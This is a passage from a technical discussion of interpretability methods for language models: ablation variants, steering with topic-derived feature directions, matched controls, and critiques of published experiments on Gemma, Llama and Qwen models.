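Zero is a normal value for neuron B but not for neuron A. Later layers may depend on neuron A's steady output of about 4, so setting it to zero could damage the model's predictions on every subject. Mean ablation keeps that steady output and removes only what distinguishes the legal passage, but it sets neuron B to 2, a value it never has.

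Copied activations are values that the neuron can take, and copying a whole group from the same token also preserves their combination. Copying also allows a more precise prediction than zero ablation. If the group represents the subject of the text, copying its activations from a cooking passage into a legal one should make cooking words more likely, whereas setting them to zero should only make legal words less likely. The copied values can still be inconsistent with the rest of the network, which continues to process the legal text.

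*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses a test called an interchange intervention, which copies a neuron's value from one prompt into another. For example, the model is given "The year after 2023 is", but a neuron is set to the value it had when the prompt mentioned the year 2000. If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. The two prompts have the same form, so it is clear which token to copy from. Tokens in passages of different lengths don't correspond in this way, so a researcher might instead set each neuron to its average value over many cooking passages.

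An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so if a researcher sets some features to zero and replaces the model's activations with the decoder's output, the reconstruction error also affects the loss. For example, if the loss rises by 0.15 with those features removed, but by 0.10 when the SAE rebuilds the activations with every feature kept, only 0.05 is due to the ablation. Subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the original activations avoids this problem.

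### Steering with mechanistic topics

In their steering experiments, Zheng and colleagues divide the weighted sum of a topic's feature directions by its length, which gives a direction s_k of length 1. They then set the strength of that direction to a chosen value λ:

x′ = x + (λ − p) s_k

Here x is the model's activation vector and p is its current strength along s_k, measured after subtracting a constant offset. For example, if the offset is zero, s_k = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), then λ = 10 gives (10, 4) and λ = 0 gives (0, 4). Setting λ to zero ablates the topic's direction. The features come from layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B, but the intervention applies at every layer and every token.

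**Win rates.** Gemma continued the prompt "A text about" five times with steering, at strengths from 10 to 50, and five times without. GPT-4o mini then picked the continuation that was most relevant to a summary of the topic. A win meant that it picked any of the five steered texts, so steering with no effect would win about half the time. Zheng and colleagues ran ten trials per topic and also measured perplexity, which is lower when the unsteered model finds a text more predictable. These are the results for mechanistic LDA:

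| Collection | Win rate | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, λ = 20 | Perplexity, λ = 30 | Perplexity, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 88.7% | 6.23 | 6.93 | 7.97 | 14.52 |
| Congressional bills | 98.9% | 6.24 | 6.83 | 8.04 | 12.49 |
| Wikipedia articles | 95.1% | 6.24 | 7.04 | 7.72 | 13.03 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.6% | 6.23 | 7.14 | 8.62 | 17.11 |
| News stories | 96.6% | 6.24 | 6.72 | 7.49 | 11.02 |
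| Emotional comments | 84.4% | 6.25 | 6.61 | 7.83 | 20.13 |
| Poems | 85.8% | 6.23 | 7.19 | 8.89 | 16.86 |
| Fiction | 87.7% | 6.22 | 7.00 | 8.24 | 16.95 |

For a topic about college and professional sports, the text at λ = 10 described a book on the history of a place, and the text at λ = 20 was about the coronavirus. From λ = 30 upwards, every example was about basketball.

The win rate can be much higher than the success rate at any single strength, because only one of the five strengths has to work. Suppose each steered text had a 30% chance of being on topic, independently of the others, and the unsteered texts were never on topic. At least one of the five steered texts would then be on topic in 83% of trials, and picking at random in the remaining trials would raise the win rate to about 92%.

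Strong steering produced most of the wins. GPT-4o mini picked the text steered at λ = 50 in 34.5% of trials, at λ = 40 in 28.0%, at λ = 30 in 17.9% and at λ = 10 in only 2.8%. It picked each unsteered text in about 1.6% of trials on average. The strengths that won most often also raised perplexity most. Zheng and colleagues describe the perplexities as close to the baseline, which is reasonable up to about λ = 20 but not at λ = 50, where they roughly double or triple. Part of the rise may be harmless, since the unsteered model would assign a low probability to any sudden turn to college basketball. But some of the strongly steered examples are also ungrammatical, and GPT-4o mini judged only relevance.

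**Likelihood of real documents.** Another test uses existing documents instead of generated text. For each topic, Zheng and colleagues chose three to ten documents in which the topic was prominent and an equal number in which another topic was. They paired the documents and calculated

Δ(λ) = average of log P(on-topic document) − log P(off-topic document)

with both probabilities coming from the steered model. This difference was negative at λ = 0 and generally became positive as λ rose. Zheng and colleagues interpret the negative value as a successful ablation that makes on-topic documents less likely.

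However, the published formula does not subtract the difference between on-topic and off-topic documents in the unmodified model. If an on-topic document has a log probability of −250 in a normal run and an off-topic one has −240, the difference is already −10. An ablation that lowered both by 5 would have no specific effect, but the difference would still be −10. The increase with λ is better evidence because the documents stay the same, so any difference between them in a normal run cancels out.

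Zheng and colleagues also built directions from only the topic's top 1, 5 or 10 features. The direction built from all features produced the largest differences. Every direction has length 1, so this advantage cannot come from a larger change to the activations. The result suggests that the less probable features in a topic carry useful information, which supports treating the topic as a group of features instead of choosing its best one.

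The two tests can give different results. The mechanistic version of BERTopic had a higher win rate than mechanistic LDA on seven of the eight collections, but steering with its topics did not always make on-topic documents more likely than off-topic ones. Steering generated text towards a subject is apparently easier than improving the model's predictions on real texts about it.

Neither test shows that Gemma normally uses these directions. The steered strength is the same at every token, whereas it would vary in ordinary text, and the later layers may respond unusually to such a constant push. Zheng and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions of the same length. Random directions probably wouldn't produce basketball stories, but they would show how much of the rise in perplexity comes from disturbing the network at all. A more demanding comparison would steer with the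 difference between Gemma's average activations on on-topic and off-topic documents. If that direction steered equally well, the topic model would have found the right documents but its feature probabilities would have added little.

### A matched control

An ablation test needs a control because ablating any group of neurons can damage the model in general. For example, a researcher could ablate the neurons of a legal topic and record the rise in average next-token loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token). The researcher would then do the same for a control group with the same number of neurons, firing rate and output size (the typical length of the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream).

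| Ablated neurons | Rise in loss, legal texts | Rise in loss, other texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal topic | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Matched control group | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The specific effect is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. Subtracting the effect on other texts excludes damage unrelated to law. Subtracting the control group's difference accounts for the possibility that legal texts are easier to disrupt, whichever neurons the researcher removes. A rise of 0.24 in loss means that the probability of the correct token is about 21% lower for a typical token in a legal text.

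One control group is not enough, because its neurons might be unusually unimportant. With 100 matched groups, the researcher can see how often such differences arise by chance. If the groups' differences range from −0.03 to 0.04, for example, a difference of 0.25 clearly stands out. The test should also use documents that were not used to fit the topic.

Control neurons with the same overall firing rate as the topic neurons may still fire much less often in the topic's own texts. Suppose legal texts make up 5% of the collection, and each legal-topic neuron fires on 20% of tokens in them and 1% elsewhere. Its overall rate is about 2%. A control neuron that fires on 2% of tokens everywhere has the same overall rate, but ablating it removes only a tenth as many firings from legal texts. A much stricter control would use neurons that fire just as often in legal texts but belong mainly to other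 topics, such as dates or formal prose. Ablating the legal topic's neurons would then have to affect legal text more than ablating these controls does.

### Neurons that track narrative

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, but formed their groups by correlation with a score instead of with a topic model. They looked for neurons and SAE features that are more active the more a text resembles a story. They scored short texts from 1 to 5 on the role of characters (agency), the sequence of events and the building of a world, and averaged the three scores. Using 13,530 texts scored by a language model, they selected every neuron and feature whose average activation correlated at 0.5 or higher with this averaged score. They then ablated each selected set while running its model on 394 other texts scored by humans.

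| Model | Neurons ablated | Correlation between rise in loss and narrative score | Same, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,534 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,470 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,157 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The SAE features gave correlations between 0.83 and 0.86. These results show that neurons selected only by their activity can matter more for the kind of text on which they are active. Using separate texts for selection and testing rules out chance patterns in one set of texts as the explanation.

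The random neurons matched the selected ones only in number. The selected neurons are by definition more active on stories, so ablating them removes more activity from stories than from other texts, which alone should produce some of the correlation. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since it would be the same if every rise in loss were ten times smaller.

The effect on generated text is easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues asked Gemma and Llama for stories and explanations on 90 subjects and had two other language models score the texts. In Llama, ablating the selected neurons lowered the score for agency by 0.43, compared with 0.04 for random neurons. Ablating the selected SAE features lowered it by 1.53, compared with 0.06 for random features. When Llama was asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, ablating the features most closely tied to agency made it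 write instructions instead.

Ablating the features also reduced accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama, relative to ablating random features. On science questions, neither model did significantly worse than with random features ablated. The selected neurons hardly affected accuracy on story endings, which fell by 1.3 points in Gemma and rose by 0.3 in Llama. A group of neurons can therefore affect word prediction on a kind of text without much affecting a task that seems to depend on understanding it.

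Dividing the features into smaller groups worked less well. Liu and colleagues assigned each feature to agency, events or world-building, according to which score it correlated with most strongly. In Llama, ablating the 416 agency features lowered the events score by 2.02, while ablating the 414 event features lowered it by only 1.59. Ablating the world-building features did not mainly affect world-building. Topics that look like separate themes could also have overlapping effects when a researcher intervenes on them.

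### Modules of co-active features

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, began with features that are active together within a single prompt. They used Gemma 2 2B with an SAE on every layer, and built groups as follows:

1. Run a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three solved examples.
2. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest at any token.
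3. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
4. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
5. Treat each set of features that remains connected as a candidate module.

Deng and colleagues identified candidate modules by correlation across tokens, a much stricter criterion than appearing in the same document. Even so, most modules had little effect when ablated one at a time, and typically only two or three markedly changed the model's prediction. Interventions were therefore needed to tell which modules substantially affected the prediction.

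Some effects were very specific. After the prompt about China's capital, Gemma gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating the China module made wrong capitals the most likely answers, with "Madrid" at 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". Ablating the module for capitals instead made "the" and "China" more likely.

Deng and colleagues then tried to redirect the model's answers. They asked a question in a new format, ablated the module for its subject and amplified another. For example, if the question asks for China's capital, replacing the China module with the Nigeria module should change the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja", and replacing the capitals module with the languages module should change it to "Chinese".

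| Task | Changing the subject | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformation of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Using only the most influential feature for each subject and relation lowered the success rates for countries to 83%, 83% and 75%. For mechanistic topics, too, directions built from all features worked better than those built from a few. The country modules were fairly specific, since ablating them left accuracy at 100% on the verb task and 93% on translation. Ablating the verb modules, which were much less specific, reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

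These success rates overstate how well co-activation alone can find modules. Deng and colleagues chose and combined modules by hand, partly by looking for those whose ablation changed the output in a sensible way. They then tested the chosen modules on the same countries, words and verbs. The tests used a different question format, so they show that the modules do not depend on one wording, but not that the selection procedure would work equally well on new subjects. Deng and colleagues suggest that future work could automatically select influential features that recur across all prompts about the same subject.

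The ablations also replaced Gemma's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error could have contributed to the changes in output. That error is unlikely to explain why amplifying the Nigeria module produces "Abuja", but it matters when measuring how much an ablation changes the model's predictions overall.

In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues found that ablating the common features they had excluded made Gemma's output incoherent. Mechanistic topic models use the same 1% limit to exclude features.

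### Highly connected units

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) connected units according to how closely their activations rise and fall together over a text. These units, which they call neurons, are entries of the vector that passes between layers, not the feed-forward neurons discussed so far. They identified the units with the strongest connections, called hubs, and set 1% of the units in a middle layer to zero at every token.

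Disabling hubs lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, by 45.4% in the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models and 69.8% in the largest. These are probably relative falls, because the largest model would have to start at about 95% for a fall of 69.8 percentage points to leave it at the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Disabling random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Disabling the most active units lowered it by at least 20%, but always by less than disabling hubs did.

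Co-activation can thus identify units that a network depends on, and high activity alone does not explain their importance. But these hubs do not resemble a topic. In two of the smaller models, nearly 40 of the 50 main hubs were hubs in every text examined. Removing them could therefore damage everything the model does. For example, the loss might rise by 0.30 on legal texts and by 0.30 on all others. The specific effect would then be close to zero despite severe damage.

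Zero ablation makes the result harder to interpret. If a hub always has a large value, setting it to zero removes a steady signal that later layers may depend on, like that of neuron A in the earlier table. Mean ablation would show how much the model depends on the hub's variation from token to token, which is what the correlations measure. Disabling poorly connected units did much less harm. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues disabled the least connected quarter of the units in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 11.73%.

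### Why labels may not predict effects

Most labels for neurons and SAE features describe the inputs that activate them. Huang and colleagues tested how reliable such labels are, using explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best scores under the original method. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words that matched its explanation, and only 50% of the words it fired on matched. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

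Huang and colleagues then ran interchange interventions on tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. They copied activations for groups of neurons chosen by their explanations, at random, or by how selectively they fired on the relevant words. On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation affected the answers about as much as random ones. Neurons chosen by their activity had far larger effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the most selective activity accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

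This modestly supports using topic models, because LDA also groups neurons by their activity and doesn't need labels. But the effective groups still contained hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed the model's answers in the expected way on any task. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and newer models write better explanations, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

Labels remain a problem in more recent work. Deng and colleagues obtained modules from prompts about Spain, but none of the features in them had a label that mentioned Spain, and some features in the modules for translation had labels about programming. A keyword search would have missed these features. Several of the features that Liu and colleagues selected for their relation to narrative had labels such as "punctuation and sentence endings". A classifier could still use the labels to predict whether a feature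 belonged to agency, events or world-building better than chance, but not reliably.

Even a perfect description of a unit's inputs would not be enough to predict its effects. The neuron that fires inside quoted speech could accurately be labelled "quoted speech", but its output weights raise the score of a closing quotation mark, so amplifying it would probably end quotations early instead of producing more dialogue. A label based on the neuron's outputs, like Lim and Lauw's topics, would better predict the effect of steering it.

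A researcher could write a topic's input and output labels before running an intervention. The input label predicts which texts the model should handle worse after ablation, and the output label predicts which words steering should produce. Writing the labels first makes the test stricter, because it is easy to find a theme that connects a label to the steered model's text after reading it.

### Backup pathways

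A topic's neurons can be in use even if ablating them changes nothing. One possible reason is that another part of the network takes over. Suppose neuron 1 outputs 1 on French text, and neuron 8, in a later layer, outputs

a₈ = ReLU(f − a₁)

where f is 1 on French text and reaches neuron 8 by a separate route. The score for French words is 3a₁ + 3a₈.

| Intervention on French text | a₁ | a₈ | Score |
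|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero and hold neuron 8 at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a normal run, the whole score comes from neuron 1. Ablating it activates neuron 8, which restores the score, so neuron 1 wrongly appears unused. Holding later neurons at their normal values reveals the dependence. But it also blocks any effect neuron 1 has through those neurons, so a researcher should run the test both ways.

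LDA cannot find this kind of backup. Neuron 8 never fires on ordinary French text, so it has no events there and will not appear in the French topic. Ablating every neuron in the topic would still leave the backup in place.

A shared load is easier to handle, because a topic's neurons can be tested as a group. If ten French neurons each add 0.3 to the score, ablating one lowers it only from 3 to 2.7, but ablating all ten lowers it to zero. Gurnee and colleagues removed a French neuron from the largest Pythia model, and this had little effect. Either a backup or a shared load could explain that result. If removing a whole group of French neurons raised the error much more, that would suggest a shared load. If it also had little effect, the network might have a backup, or it might not use those neurons much.
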